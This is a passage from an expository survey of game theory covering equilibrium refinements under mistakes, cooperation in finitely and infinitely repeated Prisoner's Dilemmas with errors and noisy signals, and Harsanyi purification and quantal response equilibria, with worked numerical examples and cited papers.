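Most theorists prefer quasi-perfection because it never prescribes a weakly dominated strategy. Mertens called it "far superior" to Selten's version, and *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) requires every solution of a game to include an outcome equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium. But the case for it assumes that players can carry out their plans. If One does fail at 2 per cent of its tasks, keeping the task yields 0.98, and handing it over is better for both players. An agent with a known error rate should account for that rate, as Selten's version allows. Neither requirement implies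 the other, so *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) proposes a concept that combines them.

### When only one side makes mistakes

*Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines* (Farina and Sandholm, 2021) considers two-player zero-sum games in which a machine that never makes mistakes faces an opponent that does. An ordinary equilibrium strategy guarantees the machine the value of the game but may fail to exploit the opponent's mistakes. In one example, the opponent can end the game with a gain of 1 or mistakenly move to a position where the machine chooses between winning 0 and winning 5. A Nash equilibrium strategy can choose 0 there, because an opponent that plays well never reaches that position.

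In Farina and Sandholm's one-sided quasi-perfect equilibrium, only the machine's opponent trembles. In the version they compute, the opponent must give every single move a probability of at least ε, every sequence of two moves at least ε², and so on, while the machine plays a best response with no such minimums. The equilibrium is the limit as ε goes to zero. The powers of ε matter because, in one game they give, a uniform minimum of ε on every sequence leads, in the limit, to a player choosing a strictly dominated action half the time.

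Removing the machine's trembles makes the computation easier because the machine's set of allowed strategies no longer changes with ε. In a version of Leduc poker, a small benchmark game, this one-sided method found the first player's strategy in 8 seconds, compared with 43 for ordinary quasi-perfection and 96 for extensive-form perfection. The largest test was an endgame with over 21 million possible endings, taken from the match in which the program Libratus beat professional poker players. The one-sided method found strategies for both players in that endgame, while the computation failed for one player under quasi-perfection and for both under extensive-form perfection.

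Farina and Sandholm also tested the strategies against imperfect opponents, which they took from successive stages of a self-play algorithm. The refined strategies usually earned more than unrefined equilibrium strategies from two commercial solvers, although the solvers' strategies sometimes did better in the game of liar's dice. Farina and Sandholm call these experiments, which included no human opponents, a "first smoke test".

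The concept is unsuitable for games with room for cooperation, which are not zero-sum. If the entrant in the market game is a machine that never enters by mistake, the incumbent never has to act on its threat to fight, so the threat survives. Ruling out the threat requires mistakes on both sides.

### Later work on computing refinements

*Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) considers only opponent mistakes that are publicly visible during play. More recent work suggests that refinements can also help against rational opponents. Programs for large games often compute a rough strategy in advance, then improve it during play by solving the current position again. To guard against whatever the opponent did earlier, they solve an auxiliary game that gives the opponent extra choices. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm,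 2026) shows that equilibria with the same value in the auxiliary game can perform very differently in the full game.

One example is a matching game in which one player can also forfeit, and the rough strategy forfeits half the time. In one kind of auxiliary game, the opponent can decline to enter the position. If it declines, forfeiting doesn't lower the player's payoff, so the bad strategy counts as an equilibrium. Making the opponent enter with a small positive probability rules out this equilibrium. Across several benchmark games, this kind of refinement reduced exploitability, the amount a best-responding opponent can gain beyond the equilibrium value, by more than half in some cases.

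Computing a refined equilibrium is often no harder, in the worst case, than computing an ordinary one. Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games*, proved this for proper equilibria over complete plans in games with several moves. But they also showed that finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard in a broader class of games, whose strategy sets are defined by arbitrary linear constraints. In two-player games, even checking whether a given pair of strategies is proper is NP-hard.

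*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) gives a fast exact algorithm, for those games, for the version of properness that ranks mistakes at each decision separately. Here too, a player allows for its own later mistakes. If it can take a sure 1 point or move on to a second choice between 1 and 0, it takes the sure point, because it might make a mistake at the second choice.

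### Errors that are large, shared or systematic

All these definitions concern errors that shrink to zero, whereas real agents err at some fixed rate. Suppose that in the three-action game, choosing A against C yields −98 instead of −2. Both players choosing A is still a strict equilibrium with a margin of 1, so it survives every sequence of shrinking trembles. But a player whose partner intends A and slips to C with probability c gets an average of 1 − 99c from A and 0 from B. If the partner slips to C 2 per cent of the time, A yields an average of −0.98, so B is much better.

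One reply is that trembles were never meant to describe actual errors. *Lexicographic Refinements of Nash Equilibrium* derives perfect and proper equilibrium from players' preferences. On this view, a player first compares strategies assuming that the others will play as expected, and considers unexpected actions only to break ties. This explains why a rational player might avoid B in Nash's example, but it gives no guidance about a partner that errs 2 per cent of the time.

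The assumption that mistakes are independent is harder to defend. The game theorist Ken Binmore argued that human reasoning departs systematically from perfect rationality, and that theorists should model the thinking that produces the errors. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that blaming every deviation on a tremble is logically consistent, but questions whether it is empirically plausible.

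In the market game, suppose the incumbent faces a new entrant in each of many towns and fights the first one. If the fight was an independent slip, it does not help predict what the incumbent will do next, and the second entrant should enter. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of incumbents always fight, while the rest fight only by mistake, 1 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the incumbent is one that always fights is about 50 per cent after one fight and 99 per cent after two. An entrant does better to stay out once the probability of a fight exceeds two-thirds, so two fights are enough to deter it.

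An ordinary incumbent then has a reason to fight early entrants on purpose, which makes early fights weaker evidence that it prefers fighting. Van Damme describes several models that account for this. In them, even a tiny probability that the incumbent prefers fighting makes ordinary incumbents fight while many towns remain, and entrants stay out. Independent trembles of the same size would not change the original prediction of entry.

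Some conclusions hold whatever the source of the errors. A weakly dominated strategy does worse than the strategy that dominates it whenever every combination of the other players' actions has some probability, even if their errors are correlated. The margin bound also holds, because it depends only on the total probability that another player departs from the equilibrium. If errors are systematic, however, that probability has to be the one for the situation at hand. A partner that errs in 1 per cent of all encounters may err every time it receives a message in a particular format, and the average would then greatly understate the chance that it errs on the next such message.

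Perfection is least informative about equilibria that survive some trembles but not others. In the original three-action game, (B, B) is perfect, but a player whose partner intends B should choose B only if the partner slips to C at least half as often as to A. These frequencies depend on the particular partner, so finding them out requires a record of that partner's mistakes.

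## Do near-optimal or error-prone agents cooperate more or less in repeated games?

When players meet repeatedly, each can base its cooperation on the other's past actions, including mistakes, so small imperfections can help or harm cooperation. In a game with a known last round, exact optimisers never cooperate, while players who overlook small gains can cooperate almost throughout. If the game has no known end, exact optimisers can cooperate forever, but occasional errors can ruin this.

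### Why exact players defect in every round

Suppose two players know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 100 times. In round 100 there are no later rounds to influence, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round 99 both foresee this and know that nothing they do can change it, so they defect again. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and each player ends with 100 points instead of the 300 they would have earned by always cooperating.

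This argument, called backward induction, requires each player to be sure that the other will defect in the last round, sure that the other is sure of this too, and so on back to the first round.

### Overlooking a small gain

Suppose instead that both players use grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every remaining round. A player who defects in round 100 gets 5 instead of 3. A player who first defects in round 99 also gains 2 in that round but then gets 1 instead of 3 in round 100, and so breaks even. Defecting earlier lowers the player's total by another 2 points for each additional round. The best deviation therefore raises the total from 300 to 302, or 0.02 per round, so a pair of grim triggers is an ε-equilibrium with ε = 0.02 per round. In a game of T rounds, the smallest such ε is 2/T.

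Radner found the same effect among competing firms in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*. Firms that accept nearly optimal profits can sustain a cartel of any given duration if the industry lasts long enough relative to the number of firms. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, every approximate equilibrium is close to ordinary competition.

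A learning process that compares total scores might take a long time to respond to the difference between 300 and 302. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Defectors eventually exploited and eliminated cooperation, but partial cooperation could flourish for long periods first. Nachbar also pointed out that the best-known earlier simulation, by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, had restricted the available strategies, which changed the equilibria. The restricted game had infinitely many equilibria of pure cooperation and none of pure defection.

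### When the last round arrives

A player who reaches round 100 can still gain 2 points by defecting, however small that gain looked at the start. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) makes this objection precise for players who discount the future. Such players value a point in each round at d times a point in the round before, where the discount factor d is less than 1. If d is 0.95, a gain of 2 points in round 100 is worth about 0.012 points in round 1.

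Radner's test measures the gain from any possible deviation as of the start of the game, so grim trigger passes it easily. Mailath and colleagues propose a stricter test that measures the gain at the moment a player could deviate. With the payoffs used here, constant defection is the only pure-strategy equilibrium that passes the stricter test for any ε below 1.

The stricter test also shows whether small errors in the modeller's payoffs could explain cooperation. If a pair of pure strategies passes it, those strategies form an exact equilibrium, after every history, of some game in which no payoff differs from the modeller's by more than ε/2. For grim trigger to be an exact equilibrium in this sense, some of the modeller's last-round payoffs would have to be wrong by at least 1 point. For example, cooperating and defecting against a cooperator might both really be worth 4 points.

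Mailath and colleagues note that Radner also considered an intermediate case, in which players re-evaluate their strategies in every round but average the gain over the remaining rounds. If they ignore average gains of up to 0.1 points, they can cooperate through round 81 of 100, when the gain of 2 is spread over 20 rounds. They then defect in the last 19.

The right test for an agent depends on when it decides. Radner's version may describe an agent well if training has fixed its policy and the agent never reconsiders it. An agent that recalculates in each round will notice the 2 points available in round 100. If it also expects its partner to notice them, backward induction can begin.

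### A small chance of a reciprocating partner

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) assumes that players optimise exactly but lets them be uncertain about each other. One player, Column, believes there is a small probability h that the other, Row, can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

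If Row ever defects after Column has cooperated, Column learns that Row is an ordinary rational player. Backward induction then applies, so both defect until the end. Row therefore does better by imitating tit-for-tat when many rounds remain.

Column also has a reason to cooperate. It could cooperate until Row first defects, and defect from then on. Compared with mutual defection, this gains 2 points in every round if Row is a tit-for-tat player, and loses at most 1 point in total if Row isn't. With 1,000 rounds left and h at 1 per cent, the expected gain is at least 19 points. Cooperation breaks down only near the end, when Row has few rounds left in which to benefit from its reputation.

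Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has a limit that depends on h but not on the length of the game. At the payoffs used here, defection can occur only in the last 3 + 6/h rounds, provided the players avoid any equilibrium that is worse for both of them than another. If h is 10 per cent, that is the last 63 rounds. If h is 1 per cent, it is the last 603, so the result guarantees no cooperation in a 100-round game but at least 9,397 cooperative rounds in a 10,000-round game. The true number of rounds with defection can be much smaller than the limit. When Row is certain to play tit-for-tat, the formula gives 9 rounds, but Column would defect only in the last.

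Cooperation can continue even if Column knows that Row is rational, provided Row isn't sure that Column knows it. Row then keeps up the imitation in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column plays along because it profits too. The argument extends to further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows, and fails only when Row's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Two agents that could fully inspect each other's reasoning might therefore be unable to cooperate in this way, although they could use programs such as CliqueBot instead.

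Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* tested this model directly in a laboratory experiment and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well. Uncertainty about the length of the game can have a similar effect. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

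A small doubt about the other player's rationality can make cooperation possible, but whether it does depends on what the doubt is about. If Column suspects only that Row enjoys mutual cooperation enough to prefer it to exploiting a cooperator, and Row has no such suspicion about Column, both defect throughout. If each suspects this of the other, cooperation becomes possible but isn't guaranteed. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) shows that any outcome that an endless game would allow can be supported by a suitable kind of irrationality, however small its probability.

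### Tit-for-tat with occasional errors

When the game has no fixed end, even exactly optimal agents can sustain cooperation. The discount factor d can then stand for the probability that another round follows. Two players using grim trigger each earn 3 per round, while a player who defects against it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a weighted average of 5(1 − d) + d. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when d is 1/2 or more. Folk theorems generalise this result. If players are patient enough, almost any average payoffs that the game can produce and that give each player more than it can guarantee itself are equilibrium payoffs.

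Errors can destroy this cooperation. Suppose each player's action flips by mistake with probability r, independently of everything else. Under grim trigger, the first mistake ends cooperation permanently. Under tit-for-tat, after one mistaken defection, the players take turns defecting in retaliation. Only a second mistake ends this cycle, taking them either back to cooperation or into mutual defection.

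In tit-for-tat, each player copies its partner's last action, which was a copy of the player's own action two rounds ago, and so on back to the start. Each copy has a chance r of flipping, so after enough rounds the original action no longer matters and the player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. The two players' chains of copies share no steps, so their actions in any round are independent. Each of the four outcomes therefore occurs a quarter of the time, and the long-run average payoff is (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25.

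In the unlimited game, this figure is the same for every error rate strictly between 0 and 1, however small, although without errors the average is 3. The error rate determines only how quickly the average falls. With errors in 1 per cent of moves, two tit-for-tat players average about 2.62 over their first 100 rounds. With one error in 10,000 moves, they average about 2.995. In a game of fixed length, the loss therefore shrinks to zero as the error rate does.

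### Strategies that repair errors

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after its partner cooperates, and after a defection it forgives with probability g, meaning it cooperates anyway. More forgiveness ends cycles of retaliation sooner but makes exploitation more profitable. A player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points from the defection, but loses 3 points in the next round if its partner retaliates, which happens with probability 1 − g. Deterring the defection therefore requires 3(1 − g) to be at least 2, so g can be at most 1/3. The limit is lower for players who discount the future, about 0.26 with d = 0.9.

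Win-stay lose-shift repairs errors by a different rule. It repeats its last action after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Suppose one of two cooperating players defects by mistake and gets 5 while its partner gets 0. In the next round the first player defects again and the second switches to defection, so both get 1. Both then switch back to cooperation, two rounds after the mistake.

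The table gives long-run average payoffs per round when 1 per cent of moves are errors and players don't discount future payoffs. The last column shows the most a player could earn by changing its strategy while its partner kept the original one.

| Strategy of both players | Average payoff | Best payoff from changing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1.030 | 1.030 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.250 | 2.960 |
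| Win-stay lose-shift | 2.951 | 2.985 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, g = 0.3 | 2.967 | 2.969 |

The best strategy against tit-for-tat is to cooperate every time, because that ends each cycle of retaliation at once. Always cooperating is also best against generous tit-for-tat, but a player who switches to it from generous tit-for-tat gains only about 0.002 per round. So a pair of generous tit-for-tat players is very close to equilibrium, and the most profitable deviation also benefits the partner.

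Win-stay lose-shift has a more serious weakness. Without errors, a player who always defects against it alternates between payoffs of 5 and 1, because win-stay lose-shift returns to cooperation after each round of mutual defection. The average is 3, the same as for mutual cooperation. But the 5 comes first, so a player with any discount factor below 1 prefers to defect, and two players using win-stay lose-shift are not in equilibrium. This depends on the exact payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator gave 4.9 instead of 5, they would be in equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 0.95.

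For d = 0.99, a player gains only about 0.01 per round by defecting, so win-stay lose-shift counts as an ε-equilibrium for quite a small ε. The partner loses much more, because its payoffs then alternate between 0 and 1 and average 0.5 instead of 3. Since ε measures only the deviating player's gain, a partner that relies on cooperation also needs to know how much it could lose.

### When players share a noisy signal

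In many relationships, players never see each other's actions, only imperfect evidence of them. With public monitoring, everyone sees the same evidence, as when partners in a joint project see only whether it succeeded. Wolitzky (2024, *Lectures 5–6*) analyses such a partnership, in which both players see one signal, either good or bad. With the payoffs used here, suppose the signal is good with probability p if both cooperate and with a lower probability q if one defects.

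Grim trigger now responds to the first bad signal. If p is 0.99, the players' average payoff falls from about 2.83 when d is 0.9 to 2.01 when d is 0.99 and 1.18 when d is 0.999. Patience makes grim trigger easier to sustain, but it also gives more weight to the endless punishment that a false signal eventually causes.

Players can do better by ignoring some bad signals, as generous tit-for-tat ignores some defections. If they are patient enough for this scheme to work and punish just often enough to deter defection, each averages 3 − 2(1 − p)/(p − q), which is 2.5 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.5. More patience doesn't raise this average, and Wolitzky shows that no equilibrium in which the players always act alike can do better.

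The loss arises because a bad signal is equally strong evidence against both players, so the punishment has to hurt both. Separate signals about each player avoid this. Suppose that each player's own signal is good with probability 0.9 if it cooperates and 0.5 if it defects, and that a player with a bad signal must transfer 5 points to the other. Defecting raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.4, so the defector loses 2 more points on average, which cancels the gain from defecting. When both cooperate, the transfers balance on average and each player keeps the full 3 points, even though one signal in ten is wrong.

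Patient players don't need money for this, because they can transfer value through future play. For example, a player with a bad signal might have to cooperate for a while as the other defects. Fudenberg, David Levine and Maskin used this idea in 1994 to prove the folk theorem for imperfect public monitoring. If the signals let players tell one player's deviations from another's, equilibrium payoffs can get arbitrarily close to any in the usual folk-theorem range as d approaches 1. A fixed level of noise therefore doesn't reduce the payoffs that very patient players can achieve, though the strategies that achieve them may have to change with the noise.

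*Folk Theorems, Second Version* makes the related criticism that these constructed equilibria often depend on players knowing the signal probabilities precisely. In the example, a payment of 5 would no longer deter defection if defecting raised the chance of a bad signal by only 0.3. A payment of 10 would work for any increase above 0.2, and the payments would still balance on average. *Repeated Games Where the Payoffs and Monitoring Structure Are Unknown* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2010) gives conditions under which a folk theorem holds even when players are uncertain about both the payoffs and the signals.

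Correlated errors can even help players cooperate. Suppose there is a signal about each player's action, and errors always reverse both signals at once. The signals then match when both players cooperate, even if both signals are wrong, and differ when only one player defects. The players can therefore ignore two bad signals and punish only a mismatch, which never occurs while both cooperate. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed an experiment to test how far people can exploit such information, using a repeated game in which correlated signals make full cooperation an equilibrium.

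### When each player sees its own signal

Cooperation is harder to sustain when each player's evidence is private. Wolitzky (2024) explains why with a two-round example in *Lecture 8*. The players first play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and then each privately sees a good or bad signal about whether both cooperated. In the second round, which stands for the rest of the relationship, each player gets 3 if both choose Good, 1 if both choose Bad, and 0 if their choices differ.

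The natural plan is to cooperate, then choose Good after a good signal and Bad after a bad one. This is a strict equilibrium if signals are perfectly accurate. But if each signal is wrong 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, a player who sees a bad signal knows it must be an error, because its partner was certain to cooperate under the plan. The partner has almost certainly seen a good signal and will choose Good. Choosing Good gives the player an average payoff of 2.97, compared with 0.01 for Bad, so it ignores its signal. If both players ignore bad signals, neither has a reason to cooperate in the first round.

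In any strict equilibrium of this game, both players therefore defect in the first round. This holds whenever accuracy is less than perfect, so the cooperative plan is another knife-edge result. It fails even with a wide margin because of what each player infers from its signal.

The result depends on the errors being independent. If the two signals nearly always agree, a player who sees a bad signal can infer that its partner saw one too, so choosing Bad is then correct. According to Wolitzky, strict equilibria of games with public signals roughly remain equilibria when the signals are this close to public, provided the strategies depend on only a limited number of past rounds. Players can also report their private signals to each other, which makes the analysis similar to that of public signals. Other constructions restore cooperation under independent signals by keeping players exactly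 indifferent between cooperating and defecting, but small changes in payoffs may break that indifference.

Imprecise signals limit what any equilibrium can achieve, whether the signals are public or private. A theorem by Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky compares how detectable deviations are with the players' impatience, 1 − d. If the ratio of detectability to impatience is small, players behave almost as they would in a single round. Detectability depends on the square of the change that a deviation makes to the signal probabilities, so if that change becomes ten times smaller, 1 − d must become a hundred times smaller to keep the ratio the same. When d is the probability of another round, the expected length of the relationship must then rise from, for example, 100 rounds to 10,000.

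Players have the least information when they belong to a large population, meet a new, anonymous partner each round, and see only what happens in their own matches. Patient players can still cooperate if each defects forever after meeting a defector, because any defection then spreads through the population and eventually reaches the player who started it. But cooperation cannot recover from a mistake. Among 1,000 players who each defect by mistake once in a million moves, the first mistake comes after about 1,000 rounds on average. The number of defectors nearly doubles each round at first, so cooperation ends for the whole population roughly 15 rounds later.

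## Do randomised strategies survive small uncertainty about payoffs?

Several ways of sustaining cooperation despite mistakes require players to randomise with particular probabilities. A player that randomises in equilibrium is indifferent between its actions, so it gains nothing by using the required probabilities rather than any others. If it has even a slight private reason to favour one action, it has no reason to randomise at all.

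An inspection game shows the difficulty. A supplier can comply with a contract or cheat, and an inspector can check the work or skip the check. The inspector's payoff is listed first.

| | Supplier complies | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Inspector skips** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The only equilibrium is mixed. The supplier cheats a quarter of the time, which makes the inspector indifferent between checking and not checking, since 3 × ¼ = 1 × ¾. The inspector checks half the time, which makes the supplier indifferent between cheating and not cheating. Each player's probability therefore depends on the other's payoffs. As long as the inspector checks half the time, the supplier would get the same 0.5 points at any other rate of cheating.

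### Harsanyi's purification theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proposed that players in a mixed equilibrium may not be randomising. In *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973), he supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly for reasons only that player can see.

In the inspection game, suppose the inspector gets an extra payoff s from checking and the supplier gets an extra payoff t from cheating. The shocks s and t are independent and uniformly distributed between −η and η. Let p be the probability that the inspector checks and q the probability that the supplier cheats.

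Checking is worth 3q + s and skipping is worth 1 − q, so the inspector checks when s is above 1 − 4q. Cheating is worth 1 − p + t and complying is worth p, so the supplier cheats when t is above 2p − 1. Neither player randomises. The chance that each shock exceeds its threshold gives two equations:

- p = ½ + (4q − 1)/(2η)
- q = ½ − (2p − 1)/(2η)

Their solution is p = ½ + η/(2η² + 4) and q = (η² + 1)/(2η² + 4).

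| Largest shock, η | Inspector checks | Supplier cheats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | 0.502 | 0.250 |
| Limit | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When η is 0.1, the supplier cheats if t is above about 0.05, which is roughly the top quarter of its range. An observer who cannot see t would think the supplier was randomising. But the supplier almost always strictly prefers one action, and acting on that preference produces the right frequency of cheating.

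Harsanyi's theorem extends this to almost all finite games. Every equilibrium of such a game, mixed or pure, is the limit of equilibria in which players make definite choices in response to small private shocks to their payoffs. The shocks can follow any of a broad class of continuous distributions, but they must be independent across players. Otherwise a player could infer something from its own shock about what the others will do.

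"Almost all" excludes games with coincidences in their payoffs. For example, if a player has two actions with identical consequences, any split between them is an equilibrium of the original game, but the split that survives depends on which action the shocks favour. Equilibria that use weakly dominated strategies are also exceptions. In Nash's example of instability, if small shocks sometimes favour A, both players choosing B is no longer close to any equilibrium.

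The theorem also doesn't establish whether players will reach a mixed equilibrium or stay near it. Two drivers who each keep left half the time are in a mixed equilibrium of the road game, and that equilibrium survives small shocks to the payoffs. But if slightly more than half of all drivers keep left, keeping left becomes the better choice for nearly everyone, and the population moves away from the mixture.

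*Purification* (Morris, 2008) surveys the several meanings of purification. Another version concerns approximate equilibria. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) shows that, under fairly weak conditions on players' private information, a player can replace any mixed strategy with a pure one that depends on that information, while barely changing anyone's expected payoff, whatever the other players do. Under even weaker conditions, a game with a mixed equilibrium also has an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

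### When the shocks stay large

Harsanyi's payoff shocks shrink to zero, but the shocks in a quantal response equilibrium can stay large. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) introduced this equilibrium in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* to explain experimental data. Players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and each player takes the others' errors into account.

In the most common version, called logit, each additional point of advantage multiplies the odds of choosing an action by e^λ, where λ measures how precisely players respond to payoffs. At λ = 1, an action that is 1 point better is about 2.7 times as likely as the alternative. In the inspection game, the inspector then checks with probability 0.66 and the supplier cheats with probability 0.42. At λ = 10, these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.26, close to those of the exact equilibrium.

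The two theories also make different predictions about what happens when payoffs change. Suppose the inspector's reward for catching a cheat rises from 3 to 9. In the exact equilibrium, the supplier's cheating rate falls from 0.25 to 0.10, but the inspector still checks half the time, because the checking rate depends only on the supplier's payoffs. In the logit equilibrium with λ = 1, the supplier's cheating rate falls from 0.42 to 0.31, and the inspector's checking rate rises from 0.66 to 0.89, as one might expect of a real inspector.

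With small shocks to the payoffs, both players still defect in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but in a logit equilibrium with λ = 1 each player cooperates about 23 per cent of the time.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the errors vanish, and that in almost all games they select a single one. When the errors are large, the predictions depend heavily on their assumed distribution. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that without further restrictions on the errors, the theory can fit any behaviour in any simultaneous-move game. Suppose the inspector checks 90 per cent of the time and the supplier cheats 90 per cent of the time. Cheating is then worse for the supplier by 0.8 points on average. But if an error adds 1 point to the payoff from cheating nine times in ten and subtracts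 9 points otherwise, it averages zero and still makes the supplier prefer cheating 90 per cent of the time. Predicting what an agent will do therefore requires independent evidence about its errors.

### Cooperation that depends on indifference

In repeated games where each player sees only its own noisy signal, the best-known way to sustain cooperation is a belief-free equilibrium. After any history, neither player could gain by changing its strategy, even if it secretly learned what the other had seen. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki constructed such equilibria for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2002, using strategies that depend only on the previous round.

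Here is an illustration with perfect signals and a discount factor of 0.8. Both players cooperate with these probabilities:

| What happened in the last round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.9 |
| One cooperated and one defected | 0.4 |
| Both defected | 0.15 |

A player's expected discounted total from the current round onwards is 13 points if the partner is about to cooperate and 8 if the partner is about to defect, whatever the player does. Against a cooperating partner, cooperation gives 3 points now and leaves the partner cooperating next round with probability 0.9, for a total of 3 + 0.8 × (0.9 × 13 + 0.1 × 8) = 13. Defection gives 5 points now but lowers that probability to 0.4, for a total of 5 + 0.8 × (0.4 × 13 + 0.6 × 8) = 13.

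This indifference solves the problem in Wolitzky's two-round example, where players did better to ignore bad private signals. In a belief-free equilibrium, a player's actions are all equally good, so it gains nothing by ignoring its signal. But it also gains nothing by responding to the signal, which is why small payoff shocks threaten the equilibrium.

### How small shocks remove the dependence on history

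Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2013) explain the threat in *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Sequential Games with Finite Social Memory*, using a version of the market game in which the incumbent faces a new entrant each period, who sees only what happened in the previous period. In one family of equilibria, the incumbent fights just often enough to keep entrants indifferent between entering and staying out. Entrants are more likely to enter if the incumbent gave way last time, and the difference is just large enough to keep the incumbent indifferent between fighting and giving way.

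Now suppose that each player's payoffs include a small private shock. The next entrant will see only the current period, so earlier periods do not affect the incumbent's prospects. The shock almost always gives the incumbent a single best action, which therefore cannot depend on earlier periods. The current entrant can work this out, so it has no reason to treat an incumbent that fought last time differently from one that gave way. The incumbent then gains nothing from a reputation for fighting, and when the shocks are small enough it always gives way.

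The argument depends on players moving one at a time. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma they move simultaneously, and one player may respond to the last round because the other is also responding to it.

Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied a game in which players observe each other's actions perfectly and each receives a new private payoff shock every round, independent across players and rounds. For almost all distributions of the shocks, none of Ely and Välimäki's one-round-memory equilibria is a limit of one-round-memory equilibria of the game with shocks as the shocks shrink to zero.

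The strategy above uses only one round of memory, so everything after the current round depends only on the current actions. The previous round can therefore affect a player's choice only by helping it predict what its partner will do now. This means that, apart from the shock, the advantage of cooperating over defecting is a straight-line function of the partner's current probability of cooperating.

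The shock distribution also determines how large an advantage each probability of cooperation requires. If the shocks follow a bell curve, a player cooperates 15 per cent of the time when defection is better by 1.04 standard deviations of the shock, 40 per cent when defection is better by 0.25, and 90 per cent when cooperation is better by 1.28. Moving from 15 to 40 per cent therefore raises the required advantage of cooperation by 0.78 standard deviations. Moving from 40 to 90 per cent is twice as large a step, so on a straight line it should raise the advantage by 1.57, but the bell curve requires 1.53. Therefore, no one-round-memory equilibrium of the game with shocks can approach these probabilities.

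The obstacle disappears if players can remember the entire history. Every completely mixed equilibrium, one in which every action always has positive probability, is then the limit of equilibria with shocks. Future play can depend slightly on earlier rounds, which lets players adjust the advantage of cooperating separately for each history. But players must also have a reason to make those later adjustments, so the dependence on the past has to continue indefinitely. In 2013, Bhaskar and colleagues called it an open question whether any finite memory is enough.

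Harsanyi's theorem does not contradict the negative result. *Regular Markov perfect equilibria* (Doraszelski and Escobar, 2010) extends the theorem to games that move between states, for almost all payoffs. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma fits this form if the last round's actions are treated as the state, but its payoffs are then the same in every state, and "almost all" excludes that kind of coincidence.

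### How serious the failure is

The belief-free strategy remains an approximate equilibrium. Suppose a random shock changes each player's payoff from cooperating by up to 0.01 points in either direction each round, with all values equally likely. Since the player is otherwise indifferent, it does best by cooperating only when the shock is positive, which earns it an extra 0.0025 points per round on average. An agent that overlooks such gains can keep randomising as before. But if both players pursue them, each cooperates half the time regardless of what the other did, so neither is punished for defecting.

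Some one-round-memory strategies survive particular distributions of payoff shocks. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) found a belief-free equilibrium that is the limit of logit equilibria whenever players are patient enough. With the payoffs used here, the discount factor must be at least 0.6, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. At a discount factor of 0.8, the straight-line condition for logit shocks gives cooperation probabilities of about 0.904, 0.404 and 0.154, very close to those in the table.

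Breitmoser calls such strategies Semi-Grim. When only one player defects in a round, they respond the same way whichever player it was, so they involve no direct reciprocity. Human players seem to behave similarly. In about 37,000 decisions by 748 people across four earlier experiments, the average probability of cooperating was roughly 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after only one player defected, and 0.1 after mutual defection.

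A more damaging objection is that a small group that switches to another strategy can spread through a population playing a belief-free equilibrium. In the example above, a player that always defects does just as well against the original population as its members do, because every action earns the same against them. Against another defector, it earns 1 point per round, while a member of the original population would average about 0.8 because it would still cooperate a fifth of the time. The defectors therefore do better overall and spread. *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria* (Heller, 2017) proves that in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, every belief-free equilibrium other than constant defection can be invaded in this way, either directly or in two stages.

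Heller reports that Takuo Sugaya and Satoru Takahashi had shown that, in general, only belief-free equilibria are robust to small changes in what players observe. Together, the two results suggest that defection is the only outcome robust to both kinds of change. Marcin Pęski reached a similar conclusion for players with finite memory and private payoff shocks. In his model, if the signals are rich enough, the players in every equilibrium act in each round as they would in a single game.

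These results still allow cooperation when players observe actions accurately. Grim trigger, for example, needs only one round of memory. With a discount factor of 0.8, a player who deviates from it loses 6 points during cooperation and 1 point during punishment, so shocks smaller than 1 point never change a player's choice. Mailath and Wojciech Olszewski proved a folk theorem using strict equilibria with finite memory, which all survive small payoff shocks.

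### When one agent can simulate the other

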